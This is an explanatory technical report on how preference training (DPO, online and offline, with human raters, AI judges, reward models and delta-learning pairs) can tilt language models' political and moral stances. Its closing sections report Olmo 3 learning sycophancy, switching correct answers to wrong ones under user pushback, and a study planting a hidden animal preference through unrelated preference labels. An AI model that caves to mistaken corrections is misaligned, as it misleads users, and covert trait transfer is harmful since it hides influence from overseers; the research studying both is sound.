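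Fresh pairs can also correct some of the side effects of DPO. After likelihood displacement, for example, the model soon produces the answers that gained probability, so the judge ranks them too. Mistral found online training particularly useful against endless generation, which a fixed dataset may have no examples of. A sudden swing to the opposite stance would also show up in the pairs, but training would reverse it only if the judge ranked answers with the new stance lower.

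The judge can only reward stances that appear in the model's sampled answers. If a model opposes immigration in one answer out of 10,000, and training includes 1,000 pairs of answers on the topic, the chance that even one opposing answer appears is about 18%. A low sampling temperature makes rare stances even rarer. In the simplest case, a single word decides the stance. If the model picks the opposing word 10% of the time at a temperature of 1, sampling at 0.7 cuts that share to about 4%, and sampling at Voxtral's 0.5 cuts it to about 1%.

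Pairs with opposing stances also become scarcer as a model grows more one-sided. If a model alternates evenly between two stances at random, half of its pairs contain both. If it takes one stance 88% of the time, 21% of pairs contain both, and at 98% only 4% do. Pairs whose answers share a stance teach the model little about which side to take, so a judge with balanced preferences would correct a very one-sided model slowly. Offline pairs avoid this problem because their answers can come from elsewhere. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), for example, used DPO on fixed data from English-language party manifestos to make two models more left-wing or more right-wing.

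Many recipes sample more than two answers and keep only the best and worst. In *WildReward* (2026), the current model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring form the pair. This selection can amplify a judge's leaning before the model trains on the pairs. If the best answer favours immigration 55% of the time, the worst opposes it 55% of the time, and the two are roughly independent, then the pro-immigration answer is preferred in about 60% of the pairs that contain both stances.

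### A judge that favours one side 55:45

A small example shows how much the reference model matters. A model supports immigration in half of its answers and opposes it in the other half. The judge prefers the supportive answer in 55% of mixed pairs, and β is 0.5. By the formula for the ideal model, the odds of a supportive answer should rise by a factor of

(0.55/0.45)^(1/0.5) = 1.49,

which takes the supportive share from 50% to 60%. If the reference stays fixed, that is the target however many times the model samples new answers. Online sampling changes which pairs the model learns from and how fast it learns, but the target stays the same as long as both stances keep appearing.

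If the developer trains to the ideal solution, makes the result the new reference and runs another round, the penalty applies only to movement away from that new reference, so the odds rise by another factor of 1.49.

| Round | Supportive share, fixed reference | Supportive share, reference replaced after each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 60% | 77% |
| 4 | 60% | 83% |
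| 5 | 60% | 88% |

After n rounds the odds have grown by a factor of (0.55/0.45)^(n/β), so n rounds with the reference replaced each round have the same target as a single run at β/n. Five rounds at β = 0.5, for example, have the same target as one at β = 0.1. A developer who chose 0.5 to keep the model close to the SFT model therefore loses most of that protection by the fifth round.

This training amplifies the judge's leaning, regardless of the model's own. A judge split 50:50 would leave the model where it started. If the model had begun with 10% supportive answers, the same 55:45 judge would take it to 45% in five rounds with a replaced reference, but only to 14% with a fixed one. Real rounds usually stop short of the ideal solution, which slows the movement. In the original example, further training with a fixed reference would then bring the model closer to 60%, whereas replacing the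 reference sets a new target each round.

*TPMM-DPO* (2026) also warns, more generally, that if noisy preferences have pulled a model away from what people want, using that model as the reference for the next round carries the error into that round's objective.

Published recipes differ in which model they use as the reference. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses the starting model by default, as Guo and colleagues did. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) and *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) instead use the previous round's model.

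| Recipe | New answers sampled | Judge | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | At every step | Larger language model | SFT model, fixed |
| Liu and colleagues | At every step | Pairwise reward model | Not stated |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | In six rounds | Mainly human annotators | Not stated |
| *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* | In rounds | Previous model's implicit reward | Replaced each round |
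| Zhang and colleagues | In three rounds | Reward model | Replaced each round |

For Ministral 3, then, nobody outside Mistral can say which column of the worked example applies. Llama 3 fits neither column well. Each round of its training restarted from the pretrained model, and the reference was probably that round's new SFT model. But many of the SFT examples were answers from an earlier round's best model, which a reward model had picked from 10 to 30 candidates. So a leaning could pass from one round to the next through these examples, even though the model's parameters were not carried over.

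### Offline against online in experiments

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment comparing offline and online DPO on political, religious or moral stances, or on the diversity of a model's opinions. The closest evidence is about other traits.

Zhang and colleagues studied formatting by deliberately building a reward model that favoured bold text and lists. It scored an answer with bold text above the same answer without it 83% of the time. They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model both offline and iteratively, with the same number of reward-model queries for each. The offline version trained on about 60,000 pairs of answers at once, all written by the SFT model. The iterative version trained on three batches of 20,000 pairs, each written by the latest model. After one batch, the iterative version used about as much bold text and as many lists as the offline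 version did after all 60,000 pairs, and by the end it used considerably more.

This matches the worked example's prediction. More pairs against the same reference added little, but new rounds added a lot. However, each round had both fresh answers and a new reference, so we can't tell from the experiment which caused the increase. Zhang and colleagues also found more formatting bias with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that samples fresh answers throughout, than with offline DPO. But their PPO runs began with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO, and a weaker penalty would itself allow more bias.

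Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, come closer to separating the causes. They gave a small Qwen model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then ran repeated cycles of DPO, using the latest model's answers as the chosen ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. These two traits grew stronger over the cycles, in some runs to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the last checkpoint and used it as the new reference. The traits mostly did not grow if each cycle restarted from the original model. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and the growth stopped after the second cycle.

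Restarting removed both the new reference and the changes already made to the model's parameters, so this experiment can't separate their effects either. It also used no judge, and the latest model's answer won every time, a far stronger push than a 55:45 split. Roe and colleagues show that repeated DPO can magnify a trait and that restarting usually prevents this, but they don't show how fast a mild preference about immigration would grow.

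Studies disagree on whether online or offline DPO does more for general quality. Guo and colleagues and both Mistral papers favour online DPO, while *CroCo* (2026) found the reverse on Danish-language tests of knowledge and comprehension. Offline DPO raised the average score of EuroLLM-9B, a European open model, by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. The paper's explanation is that consulting a reward model throughout online training lets the language model exploit the reward model's biases, whereas offline training consults it only once. This is plausible, but the experiment measured only test scores, not those biases. The papers also measured different things, and a model can become more pleasant to talk to without doing better on Danish-language tests.

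Online training may also narrow the range of a model's answers. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that online training is more prone to collapse than offline training because the training data become less varied as the model's answers do. On contested questions, the model could end up expressing fewer stances, or just wording the same stances in fewer ways.

Comparing the released versions of Ministral 3 on a question such as immigration would not isolate the effect of online DPO. Mistral released base, instruct and reasoning versions at each size, but the instruct version differs from the base version by SFT as well as online DPO, and the reasoning version adds reinforcement learning. Mistral did not release a model from between SFT and online DPO. Even that model might already carry the effects of preference training, because during SFT the small model learns to match the output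 probabilities of a larger teacher model, Mistral Medium 3. Liu and colleagues found that a teacher which had itself been through preference training always gave substantially better results. A tilt in the instruct model could therefore come from Ministral's own judge, from the SFT examples, or from the preferences that shaped its teacher.

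## Human annotators and the leanings their choices record

The worked examples so far assumed a 60:40 or 55:45 split among labellers. In a real dataset, the split depends on whom the developer hires, what it tells them to reward and which answers it shows them. Any of these choices can shift a model's opinions, even if nobody asks the labellers about politics.

### How a labeller's values enter a pair

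Annotators' political leanings enter preference data most directly when they choose answers they agree with. A labeller who wants more immigration reads two answers on the subject and picks the one that argues for it, perhaps sincerely believing it is better argued.

Labellers' taste in style can have a similar effect. If the answers in favour of immigration happen to be warm and those against it curt, a labeller who has no view on immigration but dislikes curt answers will usually choose the favourable ones. Hedging has the same effect if one side's answers tend to be more qualified.

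Written guidelines bring the developer's values into labellers' choices. A labeller who opposes immigration may reject an answer they privately agree with because the guidelines prohibit demeaning immigrants. Detailed guidelines can therefore shift influence from labellers' own politics to the politics of whoever wrote the guidelines.

Recruitment determines how much weight each group's preferences get. In an invented example, 80% of liberal labellers and 30% of conservative ones prefer answer A, which favours immigration, to answer B, which opposes it. The table uses the formula for DPO's ideal model, assuming a reference model that gives each answer half the time.

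| Liberals among the labellers | Labels that favour A | Ideal model's share of A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 12% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |

Raising the liberal share of the labellers from 30% to 50% reverses the model's position, even though no labeller has changed their mind. At β = 1, the same change would move the model only from 45% to 55%.

### The people behind three datasets

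For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It selected them partly for how closely their judgements on a screening test matched those of its own researchers, so the researchers' standards influenced the labels through the choice of labellers. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly three quarters were under 35. Labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

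Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless") dates from the same year and contains about 170,000 pairs. US-based crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between its answers, mostly relying on their own sense of what was helpful or harmless. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

We can learn little from these two past groups of labellers about who labels data for the models of 2026, but old datasets can stay in use longer than the models they were made for. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) counted at least 109,200 downloads of HH-RLHF and more than 156 models trained or fine-tuned on it.

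Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built PRISM in 2024 to study how preferences differ between people. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that participants could talk about anything but first had to state whether the conversation would be unguided, about values or about a controversy. They then scored the models' answers from 1 to 100. PRISM records detailed information about each participant but not their political leanings, so researchers can divide its ratings by country but not by party.

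### What the raters rewarded

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, audited seven preference datasets without deciding beforehand what to look for. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other in each pair. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder broke these differences down into 32 recurring features per dataset, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

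PRISM's raters disliked answers that refused to express an opinion on a controversial topic, which won 14 percentage points less often, and answers that asserted definitive opinions, which won 8 points less often. A neutral, formal tone that avoided partisan language added 9 points, and substantive information in reply to a question about abortion added 11. DPO on these ratings should therefore push a model towards informative answers that don't take sides. In the stance notation, the neutral share of v(T) would rise and the shares for support and opposition would both fall, though not necessarily equally.

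Other groups of raters wanted different things. On LMArena, a public website where visitors compare chat models, answers lost 31 points for refusing a request, often because the visitor preferred a toxic answer to a refusal. In HH-RLHF, answers lost 14 points for going along with a violent or illegal request. Developers often mix such datasets, and the model's behaviour may then depend more on the proportions of the mixture than on what any one group of raters wanted.

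A pattern in the labels can also give a wrong impression of the annotators' views. In Community Alignment, a multinational dataset from 2025, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 points less often, yet about 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. One user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to help the environment.

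These annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice rather than environmentalism, but the labels do not record the reason. A model trained on these labels could learn to avoid the subject even when a user asks about climate policy, a leaning that few of the annotators shared.

### Where groups of raters differ

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people, split almost evenly between the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotyping and emotional awareness (recognising and considering the user's feelings). An uncensored model wrote the answers under different instructions, such as to reply as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy or with a focus on equality. Raters disagreed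 about 85% of the 1,761 answers.

Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. If 50% of liberals rated an answer at or above a given level, about 56% of conservatives would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Ratings of toxicity, helpfulness and stereotyping did not differ significantly by politics, and none of the five measures differed significantly by country. The demographic questions did not cover religion.

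People in the same political group also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A rater's politics is therefore a fairly poor predictor of how they will judge a particular answer.

Movva and colleagues found group differences in Community Alignment too, when they tested whether each feature's effect varied with annotators' backgrounds. The effects of sustainability and "cultural or spiritual reflections" varied with annotators' politics. The effect of promoting traditional, cautious choices and respect for authority varied by country. These features are closer to values than toxicity or helpfulness is, although the prompts were often about ordinary matters such as travel.

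### Training on one group's ratings

Group differences in ratings affect a chat model only if they carry through training. Ali and colleagues tested whether they do by running DPO separately on each group's ratings. They compared liberals with conservatives, women with men, and white with Black participants, using the same number of ratings from each side of a comparison. They repeated the training on seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

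Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White participants' ratings had a similar advantage over those trained on Black participants' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. These differences were statistically significant but small. By comparison, training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by about 24 points relative to the untrained model.

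In all three comparisons, the model trained on the more lenient raters' ratings did worse on the researchers' measures. Conservatives, for example, rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, but the models trained on their ratings were less emotionally aware. One possible reason is that lenient raters mark fewer answers as bad, which leaves DPO with less contrast to learn from. If so, we can't assume that a model simply inherits its raters' average opinion.

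How the researchers combined ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Toxicity fell by 24 points when they kept every rating, 23 when they averaged them, 16 when they took a majority vote, and 4 when they used only unanimous ratings. The unanimous set was small, which may explain its weak result. But averaging and majority voting both reduce several ratings to one per answer, so the gap between them is probably because a majority vote discards how strongly people felt and what the minority thought.

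This experiment shows that ratings from different groups can produce measurably different models. Ali and colleagues tested only toxicity and emotional awareness, not the models' positions on contested questions, so the experiment does not show that a model trained on conservatives' ratings becomes conservative. Their sample contained nearly three times as many liberals as conservatives, but the equal-sized subsets kept this imbalance from dominating the political comparison.

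### Neutral conversations rated in four countries

Two researchers at Stanford University ran a small exploratory experiment with PRISM to test whether ratings of everyday conversations could carry a country's political and social attitudes into a model. They used only PRISM's unguided conversations and left out those that participants had labelled as being about values or controversies.

They trained four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on ratings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Each copy had about 600 preference pairs, each made of the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers to a prompt. Training ran for three passes over the pairs in batches of 16, a little over 100 steps in total, with β = 0.1. They trained only a small set of added parameters and froze the original ones.

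The researchers then gave the models questions from GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey and the World Values Survey, along with the answers that people in each country gave. They measured the similarity between model m and country c as

S(m, c) = average over questions q of [ 1 − JSD( P_m(q), P_c(q) ) ],

where P_m(q) is the model's probability for each possible answer and P_c(q) is the share of people in the country who chose it. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A score of 1 means that the model's probabilities match the country's answers exactly.

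All four models scored about 0.74 against American and British opinion and between 0.70 and 0.72 against Chilean and Mexican opinion. The researchers calculated each model's own-country advantage, its score for its own country minus its average score for the other three.

| Country of the raters | Own-country advantage |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
| Chile | −0.033 |
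| Mexico | −0.016 |

None of these figures differed reliably from zero. The pattern of plus and minus signs isn't evidence of transfer either, because every model matched American and British opinion better, whoever had rated its data. A fairer test is to compare different models against the same country's opinion. On that test, the British-trained model was slightly closer to Chilean opinion than the Chilean-trained model was, by 0.0024, which is the opposite of what transfer would produce.

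The models did differ slightly in style. The researchers compared 290 answers to neutral prompts from the American-trained and British-trained models on 22 features of writing. The American-trained model used more colons and a somewhat more varied vocabulary, and the British-trained model used more question marks. The other 19 features showed no reliable difference, and chance alone would produce about one difference among the 22. A classifier identified the model from its style 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

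The researchers warn that their null result does not prove that such transfer never happens. They had little data and used a single small base model, whose opinions from pretraining may have outweighed anything it learned from 600 pairs. The Chilean and Mexican models were trained on less data and tested on only 200 to 500 questions, compared with about 1,000 for the other two. The survey questions may also be too coarse to detect small shifts. The study compared the four trained models only with one another, so it could not detect a change in opinion that DPO had caused in all of them.

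The ratings may have contained little for a model to learn. The minimum gap between a chosen and a rejected answer was only 2 points on PRISM's 100-point scale, although many gaps must have been wider. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found 683 cases in which a PRISM participant had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

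The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few hundred ratings of small talk do not have a strong hidden effect, at least in a model of this size. It provides little evidence about the effect of rating answers on abortion or immigration, where labellers can choose the side they agree with.

### The case that labels mostly record style

If the two answers in most preference pairs differ in style rather than values, labellers' politics should have little influence on the model. Some of the audit evidence supports this. Movva and colleagues found that the answers in PRISM differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. In Community Alignment, annotators' preferences between paragraphs and bulleted lists varied about twice as much as their preferences on any other feature, including sustainability. Most favoured lists, but an estimated 18% preferred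 paragraphs.

Obi and colleagues seem to offer more direct support. Five researchers sorted 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF by the main value expressed, then trained a classifier on their labels and ran it on the whole dataset. The chosen and rejected answers expressed almost the same mix of values. "Wisdom and knowledge" accounted for 33.8% of the chosen texts and 33.7% of the rejected ones, and "justice and human or animal rights" for 1.76% of each.

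But this comparison was very unlikely to find a difference in stance. In HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected texts usually differ only in the last reply. The classifier read at most 128 tokens, so in longer conversations it may never have reached that reply. Its categories also describe an exchange's topic, not its stance, so two answers that reached opposite conclusions about immigrants' rights could both count as "justice". The audit does show that such material is scarce in HH-RLHF, as it was in the two other datasets that Obi and colleagues examined.

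The few pairs that concern immigration may strongly influence what the model says about it, so their scarcity gives only limited protection. The lack of variety in values also comes partly from how developers generate the answers. PRISM took its answers from 21 models without asking for different viewpoints. Community Alignment asked one model, Llama 3.3 70B, for four answers with diverse values, and these differed much more in content than PRISM's. Labellers can express a preference between values only if the two answers differ in values, which is why Bhatia and colleagues measure the value gap in its own right.

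A related objection is that many labels record no real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had given clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange. They judged that the participant had no real preference in 25 cases, mostly because there was nothing to have a preference about. In another 14, the participant seemed to have formed a view on the spot. One participant scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. Cases like this were typical of questions about values, which suggests that labels on contested questions are often unstable but not meaningless.

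Inconsistent annotators can skew a dataset's ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half did. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Annotators' ideology and demographics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not have avoided the problem by recruiting from different groups.

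Even purely random labels would do little to stop a model from learning a real leaning. If a fifth of the labels in the earlier 60:40 example were coin tosses, DPO's target at β = 0.1 would fall only from 98% to about 96%.

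## AI judges, reward models and machine-made pairs

Paying people to compare hundreds of thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so in many current preference datasets an AI system or a fixed rule labels the pairs instead. GPT-4o scored the answers to Tülu 3's 271,000 prompts. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at about $10,000, or roughly four cents a prompt. Any leaning in the AI system or rule can affect every pair in the dataset.

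### An AI judge scores the answers

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving a reason each time. Developers can make preference pairs from these scores by treating a higher-scoring answer as preferred to a lower-scoring one.

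None of the four criteria mentions politics, but applying them to a contested question requires a value judgement. For example, GPT-4 has to judge whether an answer on immigration that leaves out the pressure on housing is less helpful than one that leaves out the benefit to hospitals. The scoring guide or the pool of models can also introduce a leaning. If all 17 models favour immigration, GPT-4 will have no good answer against it to score.

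A judge's slight leaning can decide between two answers with similar scores. Suppose a developer averages the four scores, and two answers on immigration are equal except that GPT-4 gives the one favouring immigration an extra point for helpfulness. That answer becomes the chosen one because its average is 0.25 higher. Human labellers might split 60:40 over such answers, but a single judge with a consistent leaning could choose the same side every time.

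Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4 with three student annotators on 400 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time and with the students' majority 68.6% of the time. The students agreed with one another on 55% to 58% of pairs, about as often as GPT-4 agreed with each of them. The comparison used general prompts, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 favours one side on contested questions.

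### A reward model ranks the answers

A reward model can replace the judge, as it does in Ministral 3's online training. The reward model's leanings come mainly from the preference data it learned from and the language model it was built on. Cui and colleagues trained the reward model UltraRM on UltraFeedback and three sets of human preferences. A developer who ranks new answers with UltraRM is therefore partly relying on GPT-4's judgements from 2023, even if GPT-4 never rates those answers.

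### A larger model's answer counts as better

Geng and colleagues made preference pairs without a judge. For each prompt, they treated a larger model's answer as chosen and a smaller model's as rejected, assuming that the larger model usually writes the better answer. They call this delta learning because DPO learns from the difference between the two answers. The chosen answer can be worse than what the model being trained already writes. Using pairs from two small Qwen models, they matched Tülu 3's average score on 11 benchmarks.

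An experiment on formatting shows how far DPO can exaggerate a small difference. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally averaged 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer.

| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Olmo 3's developers used delta learning for about half of their preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes 125,000 pairs in which the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth the size. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations.

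In delta-learning pairs, a leaning can enter through any difference in stance between the two models. Write p_C(y|x) for the probability that the larger model gives answer y to prompt x, and p_R(y|x) for the smaller model's probability. The labels then favour answer A over answer B with odds of p_C(A)·p_R(B) to p_C(B)·p_R(A). The reward that fits those odds is log( p_C / p_R ), so DPO's ideal model is

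π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · ( p_C(y|x) / p_R(y|x) )^(1/β) / Z(x).

Only the ratio between the two models matters. Suppose 30% of the larger model's answers and 22% of the smaller model's support immigration, and the rest oppose it. In pairs that contain both stances, the supportive answer is preferred 60% of the time. As in the earlier 60:40 example, DPO's target at β = 0.1 would then be about 98% supportive answers, so training would move the model away from opposing immigration, the position that the larger and smaller models both usually take.

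### Political statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether reward models favour one political side. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and kept as similar as possible in style and length. Three public reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was widest for UltraRM, the largest of the three.

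The researchers then tried to take opinion out of the training data. They trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using base models of three sizes and four datasets of facts. At most about 2% of any dataset was political, and they removed what they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

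The left lean was strong on climate and labour unions, but both groups of reward models scored right-leaning statements higher on taxation, and the truthfulness-trained models also did so on the death penalty. Differences in wording between true and false statements seemed to explain the lean for only one of the four datasets, and Fulay and colleagues left the cause open. They tested only reward models and did not use them to train a chat model, by DPO or any other method.

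### Religious and moral answers

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer judges on full answers. The study matched 24 items from the World Values Survey with questions that people had asked chat models in PRISM. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each question, reflecting opposite ends of the survey item, and rewrote them in 16 styles. Combining these with 288 constructed user profiles gave 165,888 pairs. Four general chat models and two reward models picked the better answer in each pair.

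When given no information about the user, the six models largely agreed. They preferred answers that treated God as unimportant, showed little national pride and supported less respect for authority. They disagreed more about abortion and homosexuality, but leaned liberal on both overall. On a standard map of cultural values, the models fell in the corner that the survey's designers call secular and self-expressive. The paper places only 29% of about 94,000 survey respondents in that corner and 41% in the opposite one.

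These results are limited because each survey item appears in only one question, so the finding about God rests on many versions of a single exchange. The two answers were also not always opposites. On abortion, one might take a side while the other was only more neutral, and a judge that tends to pick firm answers would then appear to favour that side.

Style also strongly influenced the judges, most of which preferred long, formal answers. In one test, Ghate and colleagues described a user's values and preferred style, then offered one answer that matched the values and another that matched the style. The models chose the style match more often, by about 33 percentage points on average. Describing the user's values therefore does not reliably correct a judge's leaning. Even the best model picked the right answer at most 75% of the time when given a user's full profile, compared with over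 99% when given only the relevant details.

### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. One small Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". Its lowest-scoring tokens included "Hitler" and "murderers", but also "blacks".

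Other reward models also gave low scores to names of social groups, including "homosexuals" and "Jews". Christian and colleagues suggest this could be a side effect of training against harmful text. If rejected answers often contain abuse of a group, a reward model may learn to penalise the group's name. Such a penalty is closer to a stereotyped association than to a stance on gay rights, though it could discourage a chat model from discussing the group.

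A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), looked for the source of such differences using 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists associate with particular values. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than Gemma-based ones did, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about love and relationships. Even when one developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data, the top answers were "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma. The pretrained language models showed the same contrast before any preference training.

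They then trained their own reward models on identical data, varying the amount from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to make much difference. Even then, Qwen still differed from the other two. Two reward models from another developer still differed strikingly from each other after training on more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method preserved more of the original language model.

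The evidence on moral vocabulary is less clear. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the difference reversed for care, as it should if the scores reflect values. It did not reverse for authority, loyalty or sanctity, so those rankings may reflect which words a model tends to favour in any context.

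A preference for the word "freedom" doesn't show where a reward model stands on a contested question, and a one-word answer is too short to contain an argument. Still, the finding suggests a possible explanation for the leftward lean that Fulay and colleagues found. Their factual datasets contained almost no politics, so the lean may have come from the base models' pretraining, although neither study tested this. Developers who switch from a Llama-based reward model to a Gemma-based one could also change the values in their labels while using the same human data.

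### Hidden differences between generators

A developer who reads through a dataset may not notice the traits it teaches. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why this is a particular risk when the same two models write every pair. If a feature appears in a share p_C of the larger model's answers and p_R of the smaller model's, then someone who looks only at that feature can identify the chosen answer with accuracy

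½ + ½ · | p_C − p_R |.

More data does not help, because every pair comes from the same two models. The researchers trained a classifier to tell two models' answers to maths problems apart using only formatting, such as bold text and hash signs. It scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

The formula also applies within a single topic, where the gap can be larger than it is overall. Suppose the larger model gives left-leaning answers 20 percentage points more often than the smaller one on immigration, but 20 points less often on gun control. If both topics are equally common, an audit of the whole dataset would show no political difference, yet DPO could push the model in opposite directions on the two topics.

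Curci and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing answers from nine models instead of two. When they used no judge, this improved average benchmark scores for three of the four models they trained. Drawing on more models would not remove a trait that stronger models generally share, because the chosen answers would still show it more often than the rejected ones. The experiments concerned formatting, length and test scores, so they show how political stance might pass into a model, but not that it does.

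### Signals in the labels

Preference labels can carry a trait even when the answers are unrelated to it. In Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues' *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a Qwen model wrote five continuations of a number sequence for each prompt. A second copy of the model, which was instructed to love a particular animal, acted as judge. The researchers calculated how much those instructions raised or lowered the judge's probability for each continuation. They made the one with the largest increase the chosen answer and the one with the smallest the rejected answer.

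After DPO on these numbers, the first model's preference for cats in a multiple-choice test was 5.5 points higher than a control model's. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered it by 7.9 points. The corresponding changes were +9.5 and −3.7 for lions, but only +0.3 and −1.1 for pandas. A second round of DPO narrowed the difference between the normal and swapped versions for all three animals.

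This route looks much weaker with an ordinary AI judge, which states its choice in text. When Magistrali and colleagues tried such a judge, the results were inconsistent and often went in the wrong direction. The main experiment also used the same model as student and judge, and earlier work had found that this strengthens such transfer. The experiment shows that a political preference could conceivably spread through labels on unrelated answers, but its results on cats and lions do not establish that chat models acquire their politics this way.

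### Sycophancy in Olmo 3

The most realistic example of hidden transfer involves sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user too readily. Blank and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

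The preference data contained no obvious examples of this sycophancy. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and only 11 pairs included a factual correction from the user. None of those 11 showed an answer giving in to a mistaken correction. Chosen answers agreed with users no more often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). But in the delta-learning half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, and Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B on the same test.

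Reversing those labels provides the strongest evidence that the difference between the two models was responsible. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the chosen and rejected answers were swapped. Across 15 further models trained on answers from different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs had little effect, which suggests that many pairs each contributed a little.

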